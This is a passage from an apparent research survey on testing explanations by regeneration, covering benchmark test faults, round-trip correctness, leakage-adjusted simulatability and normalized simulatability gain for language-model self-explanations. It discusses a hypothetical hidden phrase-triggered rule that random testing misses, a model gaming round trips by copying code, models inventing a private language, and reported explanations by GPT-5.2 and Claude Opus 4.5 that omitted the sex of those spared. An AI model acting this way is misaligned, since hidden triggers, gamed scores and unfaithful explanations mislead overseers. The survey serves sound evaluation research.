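Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks from the same benchmark and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI chose these tasks because one of its models did not solve them consistently, so the rate across the whole benchmark may well be lower, but even these faults affect about 16% of its 500 tasks. Yu and colleagues had language models write the stronger tests, and rejected any solution that failed them. They took steps to loosen unfair tests, but some of the 20% may still be correct code.

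Fewer errors get through when experts design the tests to catch mistakes. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) audited 20,375 programs accepted by the contest site AtCoder. AI agents wrote new tests from each problem statement and one correct solution. The researchers counted a program as wrong only if its output differed from the consensus of other accepted solutions on an input the problem allows. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and five agents' tests together exposed at least 906 (4.4%). The researchers discarded another 1,094 cases in which programs failed only on inputs the problem doesn't allow.

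*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a similarly low rate. Its researchers took 216 program fixes that had passed their tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which rejected four (1.85%). LeetCode's tests presumably miss some errors too.

None of these figures transfers directly to a classroom. The share of passing answers that are wrong depends on both the tests and how many wrong answers people submit. Beginners' functions are short and easy to test, but beginners probably make more mistakes than contest programmers.

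### Stronger checks

A teacher can use far fewer than 764 tests per function. Liu and colleagues cut their tests to an average of 16.1 per task and still reduced GPT-4's score to 78.0%, close to the 76.2% from the full set. The most useful tests were those that had caught wrong programs by other models. Selecting tests only for code coverage left the score at 86.0%. A teacher could do something similar by collecting wrong explanations that students write and making sure each one fails at least one test.

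A proof can go further and cover every input in D, and the proof for `foo` and its one-line version is short. Before each pass through the loop, none of the numbers examined so far equals y. If the next one does, both programs return y. If the loop runs out of numbers, y is not in the list, and both return −1. The proof holds for whole-number lists of any length. It would fail for the "position" version, because y need not equal its position in the list.

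Computers can check such proofs, and language models can now write many of them. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, applied this to compilers, which rewrite programs to make them faster. A language model wrote the difficult parts of each proof or proposed an input on which the original and rewritten programs differ, and the proof checker Lean verified the result. The system proved all 74 correct rewrites and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. An older tool, Alive2, checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. With a limit of three repetitions, it would check `foo` only on lists of up to three items. Liao and colleagues' proofs have no such limit, but only 28 of the 148 rewrites contained loops, all of a restricted kind.

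In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) tested five models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages designed for the study. An automatic checker accepted 56.4% of the models' proofs, and 80% when the models could revise them using its feedback. The two strongest models exceeded 97% with feedback. Their ordinary written arguments were less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged that a fractal-drawing program and its faster version were equivalent, but it wrongly argued that two variables always matched at a certain point in the loop. Running the programs once was enough to refute that step. Wang and colleagues note that no single run could have confirmed a correct argument, because it would have to hold in every state the programs can reach.

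In principle, proofs like these could replace the tests in code-generation grading, at least for beginners' functions. But a proof needs an exact definition of what every instruction does, and Python is a much larger language than the ones in Wang and colleagues' study.

### When the program is a language model

An account of a language model is much harder to test than an account of `foo`. There are infinitely many possible inputs to `foo`, but the code shows that they fall into a few cases, such as y being missing or y being equal to its own position, so a handful of tests can cover them. A language model accepts any text, and we can't tell from its weights which texts it handles in the same way.

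AI model behaviour also has no specification to settle which differences matter. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, treats the specification as the final authority, so a program may differ from the reference solution if it still meets the specification. Someone testing an account of a model can only compare it with what the model does, including its mistakes, and has to choose which inputs count. Researchers often use variants of a single input, such as the same patient with a different age.

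A model's outputs can also be random. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A predictor that always says "yes" will match 70% of its answers. A perfect copy of the model, which answers at random with the same probabilities, will match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so counting matches ranks the predictor above the perfect copy. A better test compares probabilities, so that equivalence means the copy gives each possible answer with the same probability as the original, for every input in D. Estimating those probabilities requires running the model many times on each input.

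Even then, nobody expects an account of a model to be exactly right, so researchers usually report a degree of agreement. If M is the model, R is the reader's prediction or reconstruction, and s scores the similarity of two outputs from 0 to 1, the average agreement is

A = E[s(M(d), R(d))],

where E means the average over inputs d drawn from some source. Two choices affect this number. One is the similarity score s, and Allamanis and colleagues warn that a weak one may give arbitrary results. The other is the source of inputs, since an account can score well by being right about the common ones.

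`foo` shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a program fills lists with ten random whole numbers from 0 to 99, then picks y at random from the same range. About 90% of the time, y won't be in the list, and both the original and the "position" version will return −1. The wrong explanation therefore scores at least 90%, as does "always returns −1". A single mismatch fails the answer under unit tests but only slightly lowers an average score.

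The tester's one advantage is that a model can produce as many reference outputs as anyone will pay for. Some programs offer the same advantage. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, in which an AI agent must rebuild a program that it can run but not read. The four leading agents that Meta's researchers analysed spent 23–34% of their actions experimenting with the original program. A researcher can likewise question a model repeatedly, see where an account goes wrong, and look for similar failures. But the agents also had the program's documentation to suggest what to try.

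### Rare behaviour

High average agreement can hide a rare behaviour. Suppose a model follows a special rule on 1 input in 10,000, such as giving a different answer when a certain phrase appears. An account that omits this rule but describes everything else correctly would still agree with the model on 99.99% of inputs.

A researcher tests the account on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. There is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them triggers the rule, in which case the account gets a perfect score. If one input did trigger it, the score would be 99.9%, and the researcher might well dismiss the mismatch as noise. To have a 95% chance of triggering the rule at least once, the researcher would need about 30,000 inputs. More generally, if 1,000 random tests produce no mismatch, the true mismatch rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

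If a model answers a million requests a day, a rule that applies to 1 in 10,000 requests would apply about 100 times a day. It could apply far more often if the phrase that triggers it is common among the model's users but rare in the researcher's test set.

The same rule would be easier to find in ordinary code. If someone added `if y == 48213: return 0` to the start of `foo`, random tests would probably miss it, but anyone reading the function would see it. A coverage tool would also report that no test ran the `return 0`. In a neural network, the rule has no line of its own that a person could read or a tool could report as untested.

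Testers can find more failures by searching for them than by sampling inputs at random. Xie and colleagues also ran their agents' tests on 26,682 AtCoder programs that the official tests had rejected. Each agent's tests caught at most 1.7 percentage points fewer of the faulty programs than the official tests did, while random tests with the same limit on the number of inputs caught 10.9 points fewer. The agents, however, could use the problem statement and a correct solution to work out likely mistakes. Someone testing an account of a model can use the account to decide where to check the rules it describes, but not where to look for rules it leaves out.

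## How much the reader contributes to a successful regeneration

Even a perfect equivalence test can't show whether a match came from the explanation or from the reader, so it can't check the credit premise. That requires finding out how well the reader does with no explanation and what the reader does with a bad one.

### Round-trip correctness and forward lift

Allamanis and colleagues evaluated coding models by having the same model describe code and rewrite it from the description. They call the method round-trip correctness, and they made the no-explanation baseline part of it. If x is the original code, y the description and x̂ the new code, then

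RTC(x) = E[sim(x̂, x)], with y drawn from M(x) and x̂ drawn from M⁻¹(y).

Here M is the model describing code and M⁻¹ is the model writing code. The score sim is 1 if the new code passes every test and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the descriptions and programs the model might write. In practice the researchers sampled three descriptions of each function and one program from each description.

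Some code is easy to write without any description. They therefore ran the second half of the trip again with an uninformative comment, "TODO: Implement.", in place of the description. Subtracting that score gives the forward lift:

L(x) = RTC(x) − E[sim(x̂₀, x)], with x̂₀ drawn from M⁻¹("TODO: Implement.").

The models they tested are now old, but the HumanEval results show why the subtraction matters. The middle column follows from the other two.

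| Model | Own description | "TODO: Implement." | Forward lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 18.3% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4% |

The weakest and strongest models were about equally good at regenerating code without a description, so almost all of DeepSeekCoder's advantage appeared only when the models had descriptions. PaLM 2-S* and Gemini Nano 2 had nearly the same round-trip score, but Gemini Nano 2 could write most of the code it got right without a description.

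A lift near zero can mean that the descriptions contain nothing useful, or that the code is so obvious that no description could help. The baseline usually shows which. If a reader succeeds 95% of the time without a description, even a perfect description can add only 5 percentage points. Without a description, PaLM 2-S failed on more than 90% of the functions, so easy code can't explain its near-zero lift. A clearly negative lift would suggest that the descriptions were misleading, but PaLM 2-S's lift of −0.2% is well within the variation between runs.

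It is still unclear whether PaLM 2-S wrote poor descriptions or failed to use good ones, because the lift measures the describer and the reader together.

### Readers that repair a bad description

Subtracting a baseline doesn't detect when the reader corrects a mistake in the description, as a model might with the "smallest index" answer. A model given only the name `foo` and an empty description will almost never write the minimum function, so the baseline is close to zero. If the model then guesses what the student meant from the wrong description, the lift over the baseline is close to 100%, and the description gets credit for the model's correction.

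One way to measure repair is to damage descriptions deliberately and see how often models still write the intended program. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tried this with three models. On a version of HumanEval with vague descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 87.9% of the tasks on a single attempt, 5.0 points fewer than with the originals. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, its score fell from 79.7% to 44.0% when the descriptions were ambiguous and to 12.9% when they contradicted themselves. The HumanEval prompts still included examples of inputs and outputs, which made up for some of the damage.

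Even 44.0% is high for descriptions that fit several different programs. The model may have used the most conventional interpretation, or these well-known tasks may have been in its training data.

Repeated sampling often fails to expose a vague description, as it did with the function name `count_same_length`. Richter and Papadakis sampled ten programs for each damaged MBPP description. For between 50% and 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of damage, the tests did not distinguish between the ten programs. One of the original MBPP tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, other numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs all returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer.

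Consistent right guesses are the problem for grading. Richter and Papadakis worry about consistent wrong guesses like this one, but a grader who has the original code will catch those.

Models don't repair every flaw in a description, though. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) found that even minor flaws in a task description can substantially reduce the share of correct programs. In one example from *CodeCrash* (2025), GPT-4o had to predict the output of a function whose comments falsely described one step as having no effect. GPT-4o worked through the code correctly but then gave an answer that matched the comments.

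How much the reader contributes depends heavily on what else it can see. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) gave models comments while they solved programming problems. Comments describing a correct solution raised the success rate by 17.2% on average. Similar-looking comments describing a wrong solution made no difference, presumably because the models could rely on the problem statement instead, and comments about a different problem lowered the rate by 20.8%. A classroom grader sees only the student's answer, so it is less able to compensate for a wrong one.

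More detail doesn't reliably help either. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) found pairs of prompts in which only the vaguer one led to correct code. A pass is therefore a rough guide to how much a description conveys.

Readers can supply missing details only if those details are predictable. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini described 40 functions from real Python projects and rewrote them from its own descriptions. One function turns a string into a comment and adds a leading space unless the string starts with certain punctuation marks. The description didn't list the marks, and the new code checked for different ones. Only one of 400 rewrites from broad descriptions matched the original on every test, compared with eight of 400 from precise descriptions.

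The descriptions were better than those figures suggest. About 30% of the rewrites would not run, and the researchers suspect this was because the model lacked information about the rest of the project. Every original function also contained a known bug, so a correct rewrite could count as a mismatch.

The same thing could happen with an account of a neural network. A reader who expects sensible answers can predict a sensible model's answers even from a poor account. If the model makes a peculiar mistake, that expectation could lead the reader to "correct" an account that reports the mistake accurately.

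### Clues outside the description

Many HumanEval functions have names that make their purpose clear, such as `is_palindrome`, so a description adds little. Allamanis and colleagues suggest this may be why lifts were higher on code from 58 real projects (21.5% for Gemini Pro and 7.0% for Gemini Nano 2) than on HumanEval (19.6% and 3.7%).

An older experiment shows how much names alone can contribute. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation*, asked models to label objects in images using functions described in English. When the researchers replaced the function names with random strings but kept the descriptions, GPT-3.5's score fell from 42.2 to 24.0 out of 100, while GPT-4's fell only from 63.8 to 58.9.

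An inaccurate description can also pass by luck because of the surrounding code. In one of Allamanis and colleagues' examples, the original code only read the oldest item in a queue, but the description said to "discard" it. The new code removed the item and still passed, because the queue had a fixed length and was about to drop that item anyway.

The obvious remedy is to hide the clues. Smith and Zilles' grader names every function `foo`, and *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) does the same when testing whether a formal description contains enough information to rebuild a program. If the clues have to stay, the baseline should include them too. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) grades summaries of code by regenerating the code, and gives the reader the function's real name and parameters. Its correctness score does not subtract a baseline, so a nearly empty summary of `is_palindrome`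 could score well.

### Copying and the lookup table

Allamanis and colleagues point out that a describing model could pass a round trip without explaining anything, by ignoring its instructions and repeating the code. The reader would then copy the code back and get a perfect score. They think ordinary models are unlikely to do this, but that it could arise naturally if a model were trained to maximise round-trip correctness. The lift would also be high, because the copied code supplies the information the reader needs.

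Suppose a function returns whether a whole number from 0 to 999 is prime, and someone "explains" it with a table of 1,000 rows, each giving a number and the function's output. A reader who has never heard of prime numbers can rebuild the behaviour exactly, without guessing or using context. The equivalence and credit premises both hold fully.

Yet the table explains very little. It doesn't show what the numbers marked "yes" have in common or what a similar function would return for 1,009. The six-word description "Says whether the number is prime" covers both. One could defend the table on the grounds that it answers every question about the function's behaviour on the agreed range, which is all that the predictive sense of faithfulness requires. For some behaviour, nothing shorter exists. If a network has memorised the capitals of the world, a list of countries and capitals may be the best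 account of what it has memorised.

An explanation can't include a full table of a language model's inputs and outputs, because the model accepts any text, but it could list the outputs for the inputs that the tester is likely to try. The tester can prevent this by choosing the inputs after the explanation is finished, or by keeping them secret.

Some round-trip tests reward copying by design because they have a different goal. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) requires models to recover the original exactly, whereas Allamanis and colleagues accept equivalent behaviour. Requiring exact recovery would penalise an explanation of code for leaving out details that don't matter.

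### Length limits, paraphrasing and different readers

Allamanis and colleagues limited descriptions to 128 characters, so that models had to summarise and wordy ones gained no advantage. A limit like this rules out long tables, but it can also cut off a good description of a complicated function. It does little to stop models from copying short code, because the passages they took from real projects were between 32 and 384 characters long, and some would have fitted whole within the limit.

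Dristi and Dwyer adjust the limit to each description. A model repeatedly tries to shorten the summary, and the conciseness score depends on how much it can remove before the regenerated code behaves differently. The score still depends on the reader. If the model regenerating the code can guess the right function from `count_strings` alone, a fuller and clearer description will get a lower conciseness score.

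Their abstraction score is better suited to catching summaries that recite the code. Several models each write several programs from the same summary, and are told to keep any implementation details it mentions. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of programs. A summary that recites the code should lead to near-identical programs and a score near 0, while a statement of purpose leaves room for different loops, data structures and variable names. This method requires many more programs per summary. The score also has to be read alongside correctness, because a very vague summary leads to varied programs too. It probably works poorly on one-line functions, since there are few ways to write them.

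Another option is to have a third party paraphrase the description and show the reader only the paraphrase. That would break up copied code and remove any meaning that depended on exact wording. But the paraphraser might drop an important detail or change "smallest index" to "index of the smallest number", so the tester would have to account for the paraphraser's contribution as well as the reader's. Paraphrasing also wouldn't help when the description is just a lookup table of inputs and outputs, because the paraphrase would contain the same table.

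A tester can also change the reader. Allamanis and colleagues used one model both to describe the code and to regenerate it, because a description that confuses a different model could make that model look bad at coding. This is reasonable for evaluating a model but risky for testing an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently took "maximum value" in a list of numbers and strings to mean the largest number. If it described a function that does this as returning "the maximum value", another copy would probably rebuild the function correctly, while a person might ask what to do with the strings. Two models trained together could even develop a language that nobody else can read.

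A description that works for several unrelated models, and for people, is less likely to depend on such conventions. However, a weak reader can fail to regenerate the original from a good description, and models trained on similar text share many conventions. Taking more samples from one reader also gets expensive. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating 300 programs per description would reduce the risk of missing an alternative reading to below 1%, and would cost about a dollar each time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the samples can only reveal readings that the model produces.

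### Round trips through formal specifications

Computer scientists have a related problem with formal specifications, which describe what a program or rule requires in a language precise enough for a computer to check. A model can translate an English requirement into a specification but may get the meaning wrong. One test is to translate the specification back into English, and then perhaps into a specification again.

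In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), models translated 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. This check covers every possible case, so it is a much safer basis than unit tests for treating the two versions as equivalent.

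The credit problem remains, because two logical versions can match and both be wrong. If a rule forbids hunting a certain animal at night, and the first translation into logic leaves out "at night", the English version written from that translation will forbid hunting the animal at any time. The second logical version, written from the English, will do the same and so match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat a match as necessary for success but not sufficient.

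The researchers used a separate language model to compare the original rules with the English reconstructions. After repeated attempts to repair failed round trips, the model still found serious differences in meaning for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. But this model is unreliable on legal text. One of the researchers also examined 25 formalisations without knowing the solver's verdict, and found a minor error in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed. In the other 8 failures, the formalisation was faithful and a later step introduced the error, so a round trip can fail a faithful formalisation as well as pass a flawed one.

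An English description can also be too imprecise to reveal an error. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, give the example of a formal check that an item inserted into a list ends up in the right place. One version of the check crashes if the inserted item is empty. Its English translation, that the element "equals the inserted element", matches the requirement, and the faulty version gets a perfect score of 1.0.

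Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, argue that a model shown the requirement and the specification together is biased towards finding that they agree, since a model that has just read "sort a list" expects a specification about sorting. In their method, one model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that translation with the requirement.

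They tested this on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages, and scored each method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. The blind round trip scored 88–93%, which was 8.2 to 9.8 points above a simple direct comparison and 4.2 to 6.0 points above a direct comparison with the same advice about which differences to ignore. When the translating model could see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, a direct measure of how much a describer is influenced by what it expects to find.

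The advantage shrank with stronger judges. In a variant where judges could also see the specification, the best one tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored within a point of its direct-comparison score with the same advice.

Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which direct comparison won. The figures in *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) match their account, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.65 for the round trip and 0.85 for the direct judge. The round trip had 93% precision and 50% recall, while the direct judge had 73% and 100%. If a correct formalisation counts as the positive case, as most of the paper's discussion implies, the round trip rejected half of the correct formalisations, but only 7% of those it accepted were incorrect. The direct judge accepted every correct one, but 27% of those it accepted were incorrect. Someone mainly worried about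 accepting incorrect formalisations might reasonably prefer the round trip despite its lower F1 score.

### Explanations that state the answer

When a model explains one of its own answers, the explanation often contains that answer. Suppose a model assesses a patient's risk of heart disease and explains, "This patient is at high risk because of several warning signs." A reader asked to predict the assessment can copy "high risk" from the explanation without learning which signs mattered, a problem researchers call label leakage.

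Measuring improvement over a no-explanation baseline makes the problem of leaked answers worse. If a reader is right 60% of the time without the explanation and 100% with it, an explanation that says little beyond the answer gets credit for a 40-point improvement. Explanations can also leak the answer without stating it. If the question is whether one sentence contradicts another, "someone can't be asleep and running at once" gives away the answer without using the word "contradiction".

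Hase and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. As well as predicting the model's answer with and without the explanation, the reader predicts it from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. If that prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers calculate the average improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then give the two averages equal weight:

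LAS = ½ (G_leaking + G_non-leaking),

where G is the reader's accuracy with the input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak the answer and improve accuracy by 30 points, while the other 100 improve it by 2. The ordinary average is 27.2 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 16. It is sensible that leaking explanations still count, because a good explanation may also reveal the answer. "Chest pain and very high blood pressure" would let most readers guess "high risk" without seeing the rest of the patient's record. But the adjustment can't distinguish that explanation from one that only states the answer, and when few explanations don't leak, half of the weight goes to a small sample.

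The stated answer is less useful when the reader is asked about a different input, as in Mayne and colleagues' measure, normalized simulatability gain. A reader who knows that the model classified one patient as high-risk can't tell from that how it will classify a younger patient with the same symptoms, although copying the old answer still works whenever the answer stays the same.

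## Predicting a model's answers from its own explanation

In code-generation grading, the reader turns a description into a working function. A reader can't rebuild a whole language model from an explanation of one answer, but can use the explanation to predict what the model will answer next. Simulatability is how well a reader can make these predictions with the explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim set out this idea in 2017, and in 2020 Hase and Bansal used it to test which kinds of explanation help people predict a model's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes two versions of the task. In forward prediction, the reader gets an input and an explanation, and predicts the model's output for that input. In counterfactual prediction, the reader sees an input, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a variant of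 the input. Models' explanations usually reveal the answers they explain, so the studies below use counterfactual prediction.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual prediction to large language models. Suppose a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the second answer is correct. Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision, the share of such predictions that are correct, and on generality, the variety of inputs for which an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answer. Explanations from the best models of the time often misled readers. The scores also did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to give explanations that people like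 may not make them more useful for prediction.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Chen and colleagues measured prediction accuracy only with the explanation provided. Mayne and colleagues also measured it without the explanation, as a baseline. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available in January 2026.

Researchers ask a model a question, such as whether a particular patient has heart disease, and the model gives an answer and an explanation. A second language model, the predictor, receives the question, the answer and a new question about a similar patient. It predicts the first model's answer to the new question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the new question, and the researchers check both predictions against that answer.

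If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, the predictors have gained 8 percentage points of a possible 30, so NSG = 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%. The same gain from a starting accuracy of 90% would give an NSG of 80%. A score of 1 means explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative score means they lower accuracy. The score becomes unstable when A₀ is close to 1, because even a small change in accuracy is a large share of the possible improvement.

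#### Choosing the second question

The result depends heavily on how the second question differs from the first. Many earlier tests changed one feature at a time, so they couldn't show whether an explanation captures how features combine. Others edited questions at random or let a language model edit them freely, and some of the edited questions made no sense. When Mayne and colleagues tried one earlier method on their own data, it produced a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

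A second question can also be too different from the original. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The second question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader who fully understands the model's reasoning could still predict the wrong answer, because the explanation doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

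Mayne and colleagues avoided these problems by using real records. Six of their seven datasets are tables that describe patients, employees, bank customers or people in a census. The researchers grouped numbers such as age into bands, then found, for each record, others in the same table that differed in at most two features. They chose a mixture of true outcomes, such as patients with and without heart disease. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, 7,000 in all.

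One drawback of using real records is that when two features change together and the model's answer changes too, nobody can tell which feature was responsible. The score also applies only to fairly similar cases. In a separate test on one model, Qwen3-32B, NSG fell as the maximum number of differences between cases rose from one to three and then to five.

### What the explanations added

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%, averaged over five predictors. The last column below shows how often all five were wrong even with the explanation.

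| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest. Very small models did badly, but above a modest size, more capable models did not reliably explain themselves better. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more time to reason also made little difference.

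The gain from explanations also depended on the predictor. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points, while the two stronger ones gained about 5. The stronger ones had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference. Their NSG, calculated from the reported accuracies, is about 24%, compared with about 34% for the weaker ones. A more capable predictor might gain even less.

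Some of the gain came from reducing predictors' tendency to expect changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change between 17% and 39% of the time without the explanation, and between 12% and 20% of the time with it. Predictors given no explanation but told how often the model changes its answers might also have avoided some of these errors, and would be a tougher baseline.

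#### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second answer wrong after reading it. About 5–15% of explanations met this definition across the models they report. The definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have only failed to correct a mistake the predictors were already making.

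In one example, the explanation is clearly at fault. A self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Both models spared the women each time, and neither explanation mentioned sex. The models answered each question only once, so one reversal could be chance, but two matching reversals are less likely to be.

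The wider results give little support to the idea that models hide their use of sensitive characteristics, although this example suggests it. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more common than usual when race, sex or age changed. The models seem to have had the most trouble explaining how they used the features most relevant to the task.

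The dilemmas still had the lowest average NSG of any dataset, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for a diabetes dataset. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning that its explanations made its choices harder to predict.

#### The limit set by random answers

No reader can perfectly predict a model that sometimes answers the same question differently. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers put the second questions to two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guessed the model's most common answer to each question. This predictor would have scored an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so this variation explains less than half of the shortfall.

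Mayne and colleagues treat most of the rest as unfaithfulness, but some of it could come from predictors misapplying good explanations. The method can also penalise an honest explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 said that it was choosing arbitrarily because the two outcomes were equivalent. If that was true, the explanation was faithful but gave the predictor no basis for a prediction. Checking it would require asking GPT-5.2 the same question many times.

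#### Explanations from other models

An explanation might help a predictor even if the model has no special knowledge of its own reasons, because any sensible account of why a patient seems to be at high risk shows which features are likely to matter. The researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from another family had given for the same answer.

The models' own explanations were slightly better than the substitutes in all five families. The largest difference was in the GPT-5 family, where NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The smallest was in the Gemma 3 family, at 35.0% and 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. This is a reasonable reading, but the substitutes still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned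 was available to any capable model that could see the question and the answer.

An employee record shows where the remaining tenth might come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she had only recently joined the company, while Sonnet 4.5 emphasised her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. In the second question, she had more education and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet 4.5 didn't. All five predictors got both models' second answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

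Mayne and colleagues note that their main results come from tables of data and questions with two possible answers. When they extended the test to written questions about social stereotypes, NSG was only 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The score is also an average, so a high score guarantees nothing about any single explanation. The models had no obvious reason to conceal how they decided, and it is unclear whether the results would hold for a model that had such a reason.

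### Where other studies disagree

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They asked language models and people to predict how older models, including GPT-4, would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and about 15 for a stronger one. Those gains are larger than any in Mayne and colleagues' study. However, the predictors could decline to guess, and on one set of questions the weaker one was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than chance. Some of its improvement probably came from declining less often.

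With the explanations, the 28 human participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the follow-up question.

A predictor model is a poor substitute for a person. In this study, the model and the participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both guessed at random.

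The results again depended on the type of follow-up question. Hong and Roth wrote some questions by making controlled changes, such as replacing a key term with a near-synonym or adding a relevant fact, and had language models write others freely. Human accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points on the controlled versions and changed by between −2 and 1 points on the others. The language models that predicted answers tended to assume that the answer would stay the same, the opposite of the predictors' bias in Mayne and colleagues' study. Explanations generally made them less likely to assume this, particularly when the original answer was wrong.

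#### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

Models can write out their reasoning before they answer or justify the answer afterwards, and it is unclear which is more useful to a predictor. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, the explanations given with the answer were more useful than the reasoning, which was about five times as long. In Hong and Roth's yes-or-no study, the two were about equally useful.

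In their later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three small models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The models' reasoning increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer increased it by only 3 to 4.5.

Hong and Roth also tested feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that most affected the output. A program made small changes to the passage, measured how the model's answer changed, and reported the most influential sentence or word in fixed wording. Naming the sentence improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, much more than the model's own after-the-fact explanation did. Naming a single word made almost no difference. When a language model rewrote the attributions in more fluent English, the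 gain was only about 2 points.

Reasoning may help predictors more by giving them information about the passage than by showing them how the model reaches its answers. Reasoning from one model, Llama 3, improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18. In one successful example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions such an office. A predictor can use that fact without learning anything about the model. Reasoning could give less of this kind of help with the patient records in Mayne and colleagues' study, because each second question was about a different person.

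### Free-text answers

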